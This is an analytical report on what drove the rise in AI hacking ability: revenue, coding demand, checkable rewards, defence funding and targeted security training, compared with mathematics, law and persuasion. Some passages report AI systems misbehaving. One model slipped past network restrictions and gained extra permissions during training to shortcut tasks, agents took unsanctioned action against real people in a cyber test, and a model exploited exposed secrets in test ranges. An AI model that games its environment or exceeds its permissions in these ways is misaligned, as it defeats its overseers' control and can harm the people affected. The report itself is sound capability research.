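If customers' money drove the rise in hacking ability, the money should have come first. The table shows Anthropic's revenue alongside the main events in cybersecurity. Its figures come from Daily Sabah, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from media reports, not the filing.

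| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | AISI's faster trend begins late in the year |
| January to June 2025 | $1.16 billion | Models begin to complete AISI's expert-level challenges |
| July to December 2025 | $3.43 billion | AISI estimates a doubling time of 8 months |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | AISI revises the doubling time to 4.7 months |
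| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |

Most of the money came too late to explain why AI became good at hacking. Anthropic earned about $38 billion from the start of 2023 to September 2026, but roughly three-quarters of that came in after March 2026, when it had already finished training Mythos Preview. The faster cyber trend also began before Anthropic released Claude Code, when the company was earning less in a year than it later earned in two weeks. The model at the start of that trend, o1-preview, came from OpenAI. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

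In 2025 customers paid for only about 36% of Anthropic's operating costs, and investors covered the operating loss of $8.06 billion. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that computing cost Anthropic 251% of its sales in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Investors presumably covered the loss because they expected demand to grow. The commercial explanation is therefore more plausible if the cause was expected demand rather than actual revenue. But that version is harder to test, because revenue appears in company accounts, while investors' expectations have to be guessed from what they funded.

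### Whether the coding leaders also led in cyber

A company that bet more heavily on coding should also have produced models that were better at hacking. Anthropic seems to fit. Inter Capital, an investor's site, puts Claude's share of coding work at large companies between 42% and 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI. The top of that range matches a November 2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 495 American business decision-makers, described in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so the exact share is somewhat suspect, but Anthropic's lead in coding at that time is not seriously disputed. A few months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was clearly ahead in building exploits.

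GPT-5.5 weakens the pattern. OpenAI had perhaps half Anthropic's share of the coding market, yet within weeks it had a model that solved "The Last Ones" as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 remained far behind on finished browser exploits, so "near-parity" describes the ranges much better than it describes ExploitBench.

Anthropic's ordinary models fit the pattern even less well. PitchBook (2026) gives Opus 4.8 a score of 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and GPT-5.5 a score of 58.6%. Despite this lead of more than ten points in coding, Opus 4.8 scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which tests exploitation. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of Opus 4.8's training, and OpenAI may not have done the same for GPT-5.5, which could explain the similar exploitation scores.

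Google also fits this explanation poorly. Kourabi and Patel think that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and that it still used relatively little to post-train Gemini 3. But on ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the V8 sandbox slightly more often than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The differences are too small to show that Google is ahead, but the results suggest that a company could keep up with its rivals' public models at this stage of exploitation without using as much compute for post-training.

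Demand could still be a cause, because all three companies invested in coding. OpenAI had Codex, and Google's researchers also bought mainly coding and computer-use environments. Isolating the effect of commercial demand for coding would require a leading developer that had ignored it, and none exists. The comparison is evidence against the simpler idea that the company with the most coding customers will have the model that is best at hacking.

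### Whether demand followed ability

Customers may have come because the models were already good at coding, and two accounts of Anthropic's growth place the training before the customers. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* credits the company's rise to being first with usable coding agents, after OpenAI had struggled for years to find a profitable use for its chatbots. Daily Sabah attributes Anthropic's growth to an early focus on training for coding.

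Later sales figures also suggest that customers choose models for their quality. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. This figure may overstate how carefully customers choose, since many will use whichever model a product offers by default. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a more direct example in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which he links partly to a period when its models compared less well with their rivals in practical use.

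Codex gained at the same time. Its daily usage had risen tenfold since early August, Hindustan Times reports. But OpenAI had also cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, according to Yeni Şafak, so customers may have switched for the lower price as much as for a better model.

Commercial demand and better coding models probably drive each other. If customers leave as soon as a rival is better, a developer has to keep improving its coding models to keep its revenue, and that revenue helps pay for the next improvement. This loop could sustain rapid progress for years, but it can't explain the first usable coding agents, because there was little to sell before they existed.

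AI developers also want good coding models for their own work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Building AI consists largely of writing and testing software, so a developer with this plan would train its models on code even if no outside programmer bought a subscription. Because the two motives call for much the same training, we can't tell from spending on coding environments which mattered more.

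### Whether firms chose coding because it is easy to check

The other objection is that verifiability may have partly caused the commercial demand. Developers could have turned to coding because they knew how to train models for it, and customers then bought the result. The early history supports this. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) observe that o1 improved most on tasks with checkable answers, and that reasoning models progressed more slowly where the reward was hard to define. In June 2025 they still described spending on reinforcement learning as small compared with spending on pretraining, so this early success came before the largest budgets.

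Coding was also unusually easy to turn into practice tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, was built almost automatically. Its makers started with 450,000 proposed code changes from about 30,000 public projects and kept only changes that came with tests. A change became a task if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix, and if all the failing tests passed afterwards and the others still passed. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. Programmers had already written the tests for their own purposes, so AI developers got the verifiers with almost no extra work.

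Still, being easy to check was not enough to sustain demand. Mathematics is at least as easy to check as code and doesn't need a simulated computer, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, while coding remained a major source of demand. Mathematics has little direct market, which would explain the difference. Another interviewee gave a competing reason, that practice on mathematics doesn't carry over as well to other skills.

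Demand acts more independently of verifiability in office work, where it can lead developers to make tasks checkable that weren't before. Filing an expense report or updating a customer record doesn't come with tests, so someone has to build a replica of the software and a program that checks the result. A copied website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Developers are buying these despite the cost because businesses will pay for AI that can do the work.

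One supplier told Barber and Denain that AI developers look for what is "valuable" and "quantifiable". On the evidence here, checkability explains why coding was among the first skills that developers trained this way, and commercial value explains why they kept increasing the budget. The two causes are hard to separate for coding because it is both easy to check and commercially valuable. They are easier to separate for mathematics, where OpenAI's claimed FrontierMath result suggests that a checkable skill can advance very quickly without a large market of its own.

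### Accidental practice in flawed coding environments

Heavy training on code may also have taught models to hack by accident, if flawed environments rewarded them for breaking the rules. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the machine-learning researcher uberdavid suggests that this is the missing step between Claude Code and Mythos Preview. In this account, Anthropic pushed training on code very hard to improve its most valuable product, and the model learned to look for mistaken assumptions in the design of its environments. The author calls the post informed speculation, and Anthropic has not confirmed the account.

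A post on an AI forum tries to put a number on this practice. Its author extrapolates from public data that Mythos Preview made about 10^8 attempts at tasks during training. Anthropic reported that in about 0.01% of episodes the model got around network restrictions and obtained data that let it shortcut the task. Multiplying the two gives

10^8 × 0.0001 = 10^4,

or about ten thousand cases in which training could have rewarded the model for breaking the rules. The author is around 70% confident in the wider story, in which this and similar behaviour made Mythos Preview noticeably better at cyberattacks. The estimate is good only to the nearest power of ten, and it assumes that the shortcuts earned a reward.

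Ten thousand successes is a fairly small amount of practice. A developer deliberately training a model on cyber tasks would get that many, if half the attempts succeeded, from a single pass with sixteen attempts at each of 1,250 tasks. Brumley says his team can supply several times that number of environments in a month.

People who replied to the post raised two objections. Training environments resemble each other, so practice at breaking out of them may be too narrow to teach a model to attack browsers and operating systems. Rewarding a model for breaking rules may make it more willing to hack without making it better at hacking. The second objection matters because a model that repeats one successful trick thousands of times gets a lot of reward and learns very little. The author suspects that Mythos Preview found few different ways to reach the internet. It gained extra permissions inside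 the environments more often, and the author thinks its methods for doing so were more varied.

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 gives the objectors some support. Anthropic found that Opus 5 gets around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 does, yet it finishes far fewer exploits, so the two models seem to differ more in skill than in willingness. But Anthropic measured how often they got around restrictions in use, after training. If Mythos 5 had far more opportunities to break the rules during training, accidental practice could still explain part of its lead.

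## Spending and training aimed at finding bugs

Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced a model that they deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities. Since 2023, companies and governments have also promised about $175 million in prizes, grants and credits for AI bug finding. This spending could explain why models became better at hacking, but only if enough of it went into training and arrived early enough.

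### What the money can buy

Money for defence can buy new training material, such as practice environments and confirmed flaws. It can also pay researchers to train a model on that material, or fund the use of a finished model to search real software. Searching more code with a finished model finds more flaws, but it doesn't make the model better at finding them.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that in a test on current open-source projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a previously unknown flaw in 5% of them on one attempt, against about 2% for Sonnet 4. With 30 attempts per project, Sonnet 4.5 found one in over 33%. Paying for more attempts therefore raised this share by more than switching to the newer model did. Thirty attempts at a related CyberGym task cost only about $45.

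### Where the money went

The largest government programme was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of seven finalists. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million a year later, and that the organisers added $1.4 million for putting the systems to use. These awards total $23.9 million. Part of the money came from ARPA-H, a US health research agency that joined in March 2024. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* puts the agency's commitment to prizes and follow-up work at $20 million.

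The contest mainly paid for software built around existing models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, explains that teams could use commercial models approved by the organisers during the rounds. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runner-up, Trail of Bits, avoided the most capable reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones would be good enough if it divided the work well. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on language models in the final at $82,000, too little to have changed any AI developer's training plans.

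The systems found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal. Much of that rise may have had little to do with better models, because the teams had another year to improve their software and the organisers changed the format. Zhang and colleagues say the semifinal required a lot of engineering to adapt a system to each project, whereas the final used the standard OSS-Fuzz set-up.

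OpenAI started a $1 million cybersecurity grant programme in 2023. In February 2026 it committed another $10 million in credits and began a pilot that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The credits and the pilot both support using models rather than training them. Google has built two agents around its Gemini models, Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender to repair them. These also count as use unless Google trains Gemini on their results.

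Project Glasswing is by far the largest programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. By then Anthropic had already trained the model, and many partners had been using it for several weeks, so this money cannot have caused the jump in ability that made Mythos Preview famous. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

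Credits make up more than four-fifths of the $175 million. That total overstates what the donors gave up, because running a model presumably costs a developer less than it charges customers.

Using a finished model to find bugs can still help train the next one, because each confirmed flaw could become a new exercise. Anthropic's Firefox 147 test began this way, with crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Glasswing could supply far more material. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Its announcements of the programme don't mention training on these findings. Epoch AI describes the cyber gains of Mythos 5, released two months after Glasswing's launch, as modest. The findings may have come too late for that model, in which case any benefit would appear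 in later ones.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic describes the hacking skill of its models before Sonnet 4.5 as a by-product of building generally useful assistants. For Sonnet 4.5, it assigned a small research team to make the model better at finding and patching vulnerabilities in code and at testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Anthropic did not say whether the team used RLVR, worked examples or another method.

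The published scores rose quickly. With ten attempts per challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, up from 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, which was released in February 2025. On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 set a record of 28.9% with spending limited to $2 per vulnerability.

The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is weak evidence of the security team's contribution, because Sonnet 4.5 also had seven months of other improvements. Claude Opus 4.1 is a better comparison, since Anthropic had released it only two months earlier and charged more for it. Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt than Opus 4.1 did with ten. A lead that large is what one would expect if the security training worked, but newer, cheaper models also overtake older ones in fields where nobody has made a special effort. To show how much the security training helped, Anthropic would need to publish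 results for a Sonnet 4.5 trained without it.

The post also makes Anthropic's later statements about Mythos Preview harder to interpret. In October 2025 the company had researchers training a model to find vulnerabilities. Six months later, it said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its cyber skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks at all.

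These statements are compatible if Anthropic dropped the Sonnet 4.5 work before it trained Mythos Preview, or if it kept that work and meant only that it had not trained the model to write exploits. In the second case, Mythos Preview would have had direct practice at finding flaws, and the claim that its skill was a side effect would apply mainly to exploitation. The 2025 post may explain why Anthropic later specified that it had kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training.

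### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI spoke more plainly on 5 February 2026, when *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the model "the first we’ve directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". That launch post and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compare the model with GPT-5.2-Codex, released less than two months earlier.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
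| CTF challenges, as given in the launch post | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Professional CTF challenges, as given in the system card | No material change | No material change |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range, scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular, network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evasion | 52% | 53% |

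If the new training had worked well, the clearest gain should have been in finding vulnerabilities. Irregular's vulnerability research category comes closest to testing this, and the score there fell. The drop doesn't show that the training failed, because it was small and Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software. None of the tests measures how well a model finds flaws in source code without also requiring an exploit, so they could have missed an improvement in that skill alone.

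The large gains were on long attacks across a network. Even these gains are less impressive than they look, because OpenAI counts a cyber range scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, but the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of them.

General improvement could explain most of this pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex hardly improved on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, but its score rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on a test of command-line work and from 38.2% to 64.7% on a test of using a desktop computer. A model that is better at operating computers should also be better at moving through a network. The flat software-engineering score shows that cyber scores can rise when programming scores don't, but not that security training raised them.

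The two CTF results don't necessarily contradict each other. The system card counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, which can hide an improvement in reliability. The launch post doesn't explain its scoring, so the ten-point gain may come from the model solving the same challenges more often.

OpenAI's later comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, is more informative because the two models are much more alike. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On SEC-bench Pro, where a model has to find vulnerabilities and prove them, it scored 69.8% against 63.1%. The largest gain was in exploitation, from 25.95% to 39.5% on ExploitGym.

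OpenAI says this version is both more capable and more permissive, meaning that it refuses fewer requests. Fewer refusals could raise scores without any new skill, especially on ExploitGym, because a model is more likely to refuse to build an exploit than to reproduce a crash. Refusals could explain the whole ExploitGym gap only if GPT-5.5 refused about a third of the tasks it could otherwise have solved (1 − 25.95/39.5 = 34%). That seems high for a developer's own test, so some of the gain is probably skill. OpenAI had earlier released a preview that was more permissive but not more capable. Comparing that preview with the full version would largely show how much of the gain is skill, but OpenAI compared the full version only with GPT-5.5. It also didn't describe how it trained the full version.

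### Whether safety tests became training material

AI developers can also get security exercises from the tests they build to find out whether a model has become dangerous. These tests already come with a verifier, so Anthropic could have turned them into training environments. That possibility is part of the case that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on security tasks.

*Mastermind* (2026) uses CyberGym, a public benchmark, to train a model that proposes strategies for reproducing vulnerabilities. A second model, which stays unchanged, carries out the strategies. The training rewards partial progress towards triggering the flaw. This shows that using a test for training is practical, but not that any leading developer has done so with its safety tests.

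Anthropic's training and tests may overlap. The Sonnet 4.5 team worked on finding weaknesses in simulated networks, a skill that cyber ranges also test. In the same post, Anthropic says that new tests from outside the company help to ensure "that we are not simply teaching to our own tests". So it recognised that training could drift towards its own evaluations, though it doesn't say that it reused any of them.

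The tests are also too few to be a major source of practice. OpenAI's range has only 15 scenarios, and even CyberGym is small compared with the thousands of environments that Brumley's team says it can supply in a month. Training on danger tests would also make their results unreliable. OpenAI relied partly on its range results when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex needed stronger safeguards, and those results would have been weak evidence of the model's abilities if it had practised on the same scenarios.

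Converting a test into a training environment can also take more work than it first appears. In two of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets in a logging service that the designers had left exposed. In one of them, it solved the intended problem only after OpenAI fixed the exposure. Training on the original versions would have rewarded the model for reading logs. A safety team's experience of building and repairing such environments is probably more valuable to pass on than the tests themselves, because a developer could use it to make thousands of new environments without using the tests.

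### Whether the money came before the gains

| Date | Spending or deliberate training | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI starts its $1 million grant programme and DARPA its contest | Models fail most beginner exercises |
| August 2024 | DARPA awards $14 million to seven finalists | |
| Late 2024 | | AISI's faster trend begins |
| August to October 2025 | DARPA's contest ends, and Anthropic announces its security work on Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 doubles Sonnet 3.7's Cybench score |
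| February 2026 | OpenAI announces direct training of GPT-5.3-Codex and $10 million in credits | AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months |
| April 2026 | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview is already trained |
| June 2026 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber | It exploits more known flaws than GPT-5.5 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic adds $35 million in credits | |

Defence spending cannot explain why the faster trend began, because the large sums came in 2026, after more than a year of rapid progress. Early funding was small and mostly paid for teams to use existing models.

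Deliberate training might have helped to sustain the improvement, but OpenAI's own account limits how much it could have contributed. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI directly trained to identify vulnerabilities, then every OpenAI model from o1-preview in late 2024 to GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 improved without that training. By the end of that period, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could pass nine of the 15 range scenarios. OpenAI also says a security engineer used that model, along with other coding agents, in work that led to the publication of three vulnerabilities in React, a widely used tool for building websites.

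OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt, because a developer could train a model on CTF challenges without regarding this as training to identify software vulnerabilities. Companies also announce training after doing it, so the work on Sonnet 4.5 must have started some time before October 2025. Neither point puts the first announced security training as early as late 2024. After February 2026, the evidence is less useful for separating the causes, because OpenAI's word "first" suggests that later models, possibly including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, may have had similar training.

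### Whether funders chose bug finding because it is easy to check

Defence funding may itself depend partly on verifiability. In DARPA's final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. A team proved a vulnerability by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave in some other way that a computer could confirm. A contest on that scale would have been very difficult to judge without such automatic checks.

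But DARPA rewarded patches more than proven vulnerabilities, even though patches are harder to check. Zhang and colleagues report that a successful patch earned three to six points and a proven vulnerability only one or two, because a patch saves developers more work. Checking a patch means confirming both that the flaw is gone and that the program still does its job. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team.

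Anthropic had the same difficulty when it asked Sonnet 4.5 to write patches. It had Claude compare them with patches written by humans, and Claude judged 15% to be equivalent. The share of valid patches may be higher, because programmers can often repair a flaw in several ways. Even so, funders have been moving towards repairs. OpenAI now considers patching the main bottleneck, and Anthropic's $35 million fund lists patching among its priorities. Easy checking made DARPA's contest practical, but funders' choices seem to depend more on what defenders need.

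## Comparisons with other fields and other kinds of attack

All five proposed causes are present when AI attacks open-source software. Success is easy to check, public code and write-ups are plentiful, the work resembles programming, customers pay for coding tools, and companies fund bug finding. Other fields and some other kinds of attack have only some of these features. For example, if AI also improved quickly in a field with easy checks but few customers, customer demand would be a less likely explanation for its progress in hacking.

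### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research problems so hard that some would take a specialist days. The model submits a short Python program, and a computer compares the program's output with the known answer. Mathematics also has a huge published literature, but few customers pay directly for mathematical work.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

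The last step is partly due to a better test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's original 50 problems and removed seven more. If a model could not score on any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old set was 62%. A program can check answers against a key perfectly and still mark correct ones wrong, because the person who writes the key can make mistakes.

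OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set, so leaked answers could also explain its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI could not see and only 25% of those it could. Chance could explain that gap. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to missing one of 41 private problems, so it missed at most one that OpenAI could not see.

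Mathematics is therefore evidence for verifiability over commercial demand and spending on bug finding as explanations. It doesn't help decide between verifiability and training data, because mathematicians have published so much. The small market for mathematics also doesn't mean that developers neglected it, since OpenAI paid for the benchmark.

### Formal proof

Formal proof has even better checks, because mathematicians write the proof in a language such as Lean and a computer confirms every step. Far less mathematics exists in Lean than in ordinary prose, so if published examples were the main cause of progress, AI should be worse at formal proof than at other mathematics.

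In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). But nobody had solved any of the 68 when the researchers chose them, whereas every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem has a known answer. The low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the mathematics and have little to do with Lean. A fairer test would have a model prove the same known theorems in Lean and in prose.

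Lean can check a proof of an open conjecture as reliably as any other proof, but this helps little in training while models almost never find such proofs.

### Persuasion

The best evidence that AI can excel without good automatic checks comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and Oxford researchers. It included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

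| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

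The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed its lead to 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

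Training a persuader by trial and error would be slow and expensive. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour, so sixteen attempts would cost about £45 in participants' pay alone. The reward would also be noisy, because a person's rating can change for many reasons. It is still possible, and AISI withholds most of the transcripts partly because someone could train a persuasion model on transcripts labelled with their results.

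These results count against the idea that AI becomes very good only at what a program can check. They are weaker evidence against verifiability as an explanation of hacking, because AI's lead seems to have come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones, so a model could win an argument without being right, whereas an exploit has to work. The study also compares AI with people, so it is little evidence of how fast AI improved.

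### Legal work

Legal work pays well, and companies such as Harvey sell AI for it, but no program can test a legal memo as directly as it can test an exploit. In Harvey's benchmark, two AI judges grade the work on each task against a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on 120 private tasks as of November 2026. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks, because a task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion.

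These figures are less contradictory than they look, because a model that meets each of 35 independent criteria 96.3% of the time will meet all 35 only 27% of the time. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) shows a similar gap for Claude Opus 5, which scored 55.3% when every check had to pass and 90.6% with partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra completed only 7.1% of the tasks on Harvey's benchmark and ranked 32nd of 44 models, although OpenAI claims near-perfect scores for it in research mathematics and exploitation. General improvement evidently doesn't raise scores equally on every test. But a task counts as completed only if the model meets every criterion. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria, less than two percentage points below the leader, yet completed 16.3% of the tasks.

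Law exams suggest slower progress. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which law professors graded AI answers on the same curve as their students' work. OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B in 2025, and GPT-5.5 earned A+ to B+ a year later, with no clear improvement overall. However, o3 already had some top grades, so there was limited room to improve.

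A developer could train a model against AI judges, but it would also be training on the judges' mistakes. Vals AI found that the judges could not detect tracked changes in submitted Word documents, and it fixed the software. Harvey had to remove 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal software and has its own benchmark, argues that yes-or-no criteria can miss failures that an experienced lawyer would notice.

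The market for legal work is large, yet AI has not reached the near-perfect scores there that it has in mathematics. This fits the verifiability explanation better than the commercial one. However, high legal fees don't show that developers spent as much on legal training tasks as on coding ones. If they spent much less, the commercial explanation would also predict slower progress in law.

### Compiled programs

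Most commercial software ships as machine code, without the source code. Analysts use a decompiler to turn the machine code into code that resembles C, a common programming language. Public examples of this work are scarcer than ordinary source code, but because the decompiler's output resembles C, a model can still use much of what it learned from source code.

Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested agents on 20 Windows components containing 64 vulnerable functions. They scored agents separately on finding a vulnerability and on proving it by writing a program that crashed the component, which falls short of an exploit. Codex used GPT-5.4 throughout, and Claude Code used Opus 4.6.

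| Agent and tools | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 | Cases proved by a crash, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, basic tools for reading code | 61 | 0 |
| Codex, with a way to run test programs added | Not reported | 13 |
| Codex, full set of tools | 64 | 22 |
| Claude Code, basic tools for reading code | 49 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with a way to run test programs added | Not reported | 13 |
| Claude Code, full set of tools | 62 | 26 |

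The agents found most of the flaws without running anything, so a relative shortage of public examples did not prevent discovery. The discovery scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because Lee and colleagues counted each agent's best of three runs. They also compiled the list of 64 flaws largely from those the agents in the study had found, so it excludes any flaw that everyone missed.

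For proof, automatic feedback raised the same model's count from 0 to 13. This supports the view that verifiers help when someone uses a model, but it doesn't show that they improved the model in training. The zeros are also weak evidence of the model's skill, because an agent with only the basic tools could not compile or run a test program.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports a similar contrast from a search for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's own cloud platform. Reading the source code produced the most warnings of serious flaws, but engineers judged many overstated or impossible to exploit. Agents that could interact with the live system found a real five-step attack, in one case for under £150 in tokens. *Veritas* (2026), a system for analysing compiled programs, also runs the program to confirm suspected flaws.

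### Smart contracts and industrial equipment

Smart contract exploits are nearly ideal for automatic checking, because a simulation can count the money an exploit moves. The contracts' code is also public, as are records of past attacks. Mythos Preview's success on all 12 of the newest contracts it faced therefore fits both the verifiability and training-data explanations. It fits the commercial-demand explanation less well, since smart contracts are a small part of the market for coding tools.

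Industrial control systems are harder to practise on. A program can check whether an attack disrupted a simulated plant, but someone has to build a faithful simulation, and much of the equipment is specialised and has little public documentation.

Mythos Preview solved "Cooling Tower" three times, and *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes how an AI system called CAI reached the top ten in the 48-hour Dragos OT CTF 2025. But the contest's challenges covered malware analysis, network traffic, reverse engineering and threat intelligence, which overlap heavily with ordinary security work. Neither result is a good measure of how well AI can disrupt real equipment. Public examples and good checks are both scarcer in this field, so the case cannot separate those two causes.

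### Deceiving people

Many real intrusions begin by tricking an employee. A program can record whether a simulated employee gave up a password, but the simulation may be much easier or harder to fool than a person. Scam messages and advice on spotting them are public, but complete records of successful deceptions are probably rarer.

None of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index gives a separate score for deceiving people. The persuasion study offers limited, indirect evidence, because participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. But persuading a stranger on a policy question is a different task from getting an employee to break a security rule.

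AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July 2026. One incident can show that such behaviour happens, but not how often it would succeed. AI's skill at this part of hacking is therefore unknown, and the lack of a score is not evidence of weakness.

### Staying undetected

A program can count alerts, but a lack of alerts shows only that one set of defences missed the intruder. Attackers' techniques are widely documented, while companies keep many details of their monitoring private.

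AISI's main ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so they provide almost no evidence about stealth. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The same gaps remained when AISI compared open and closed models in July 2026.

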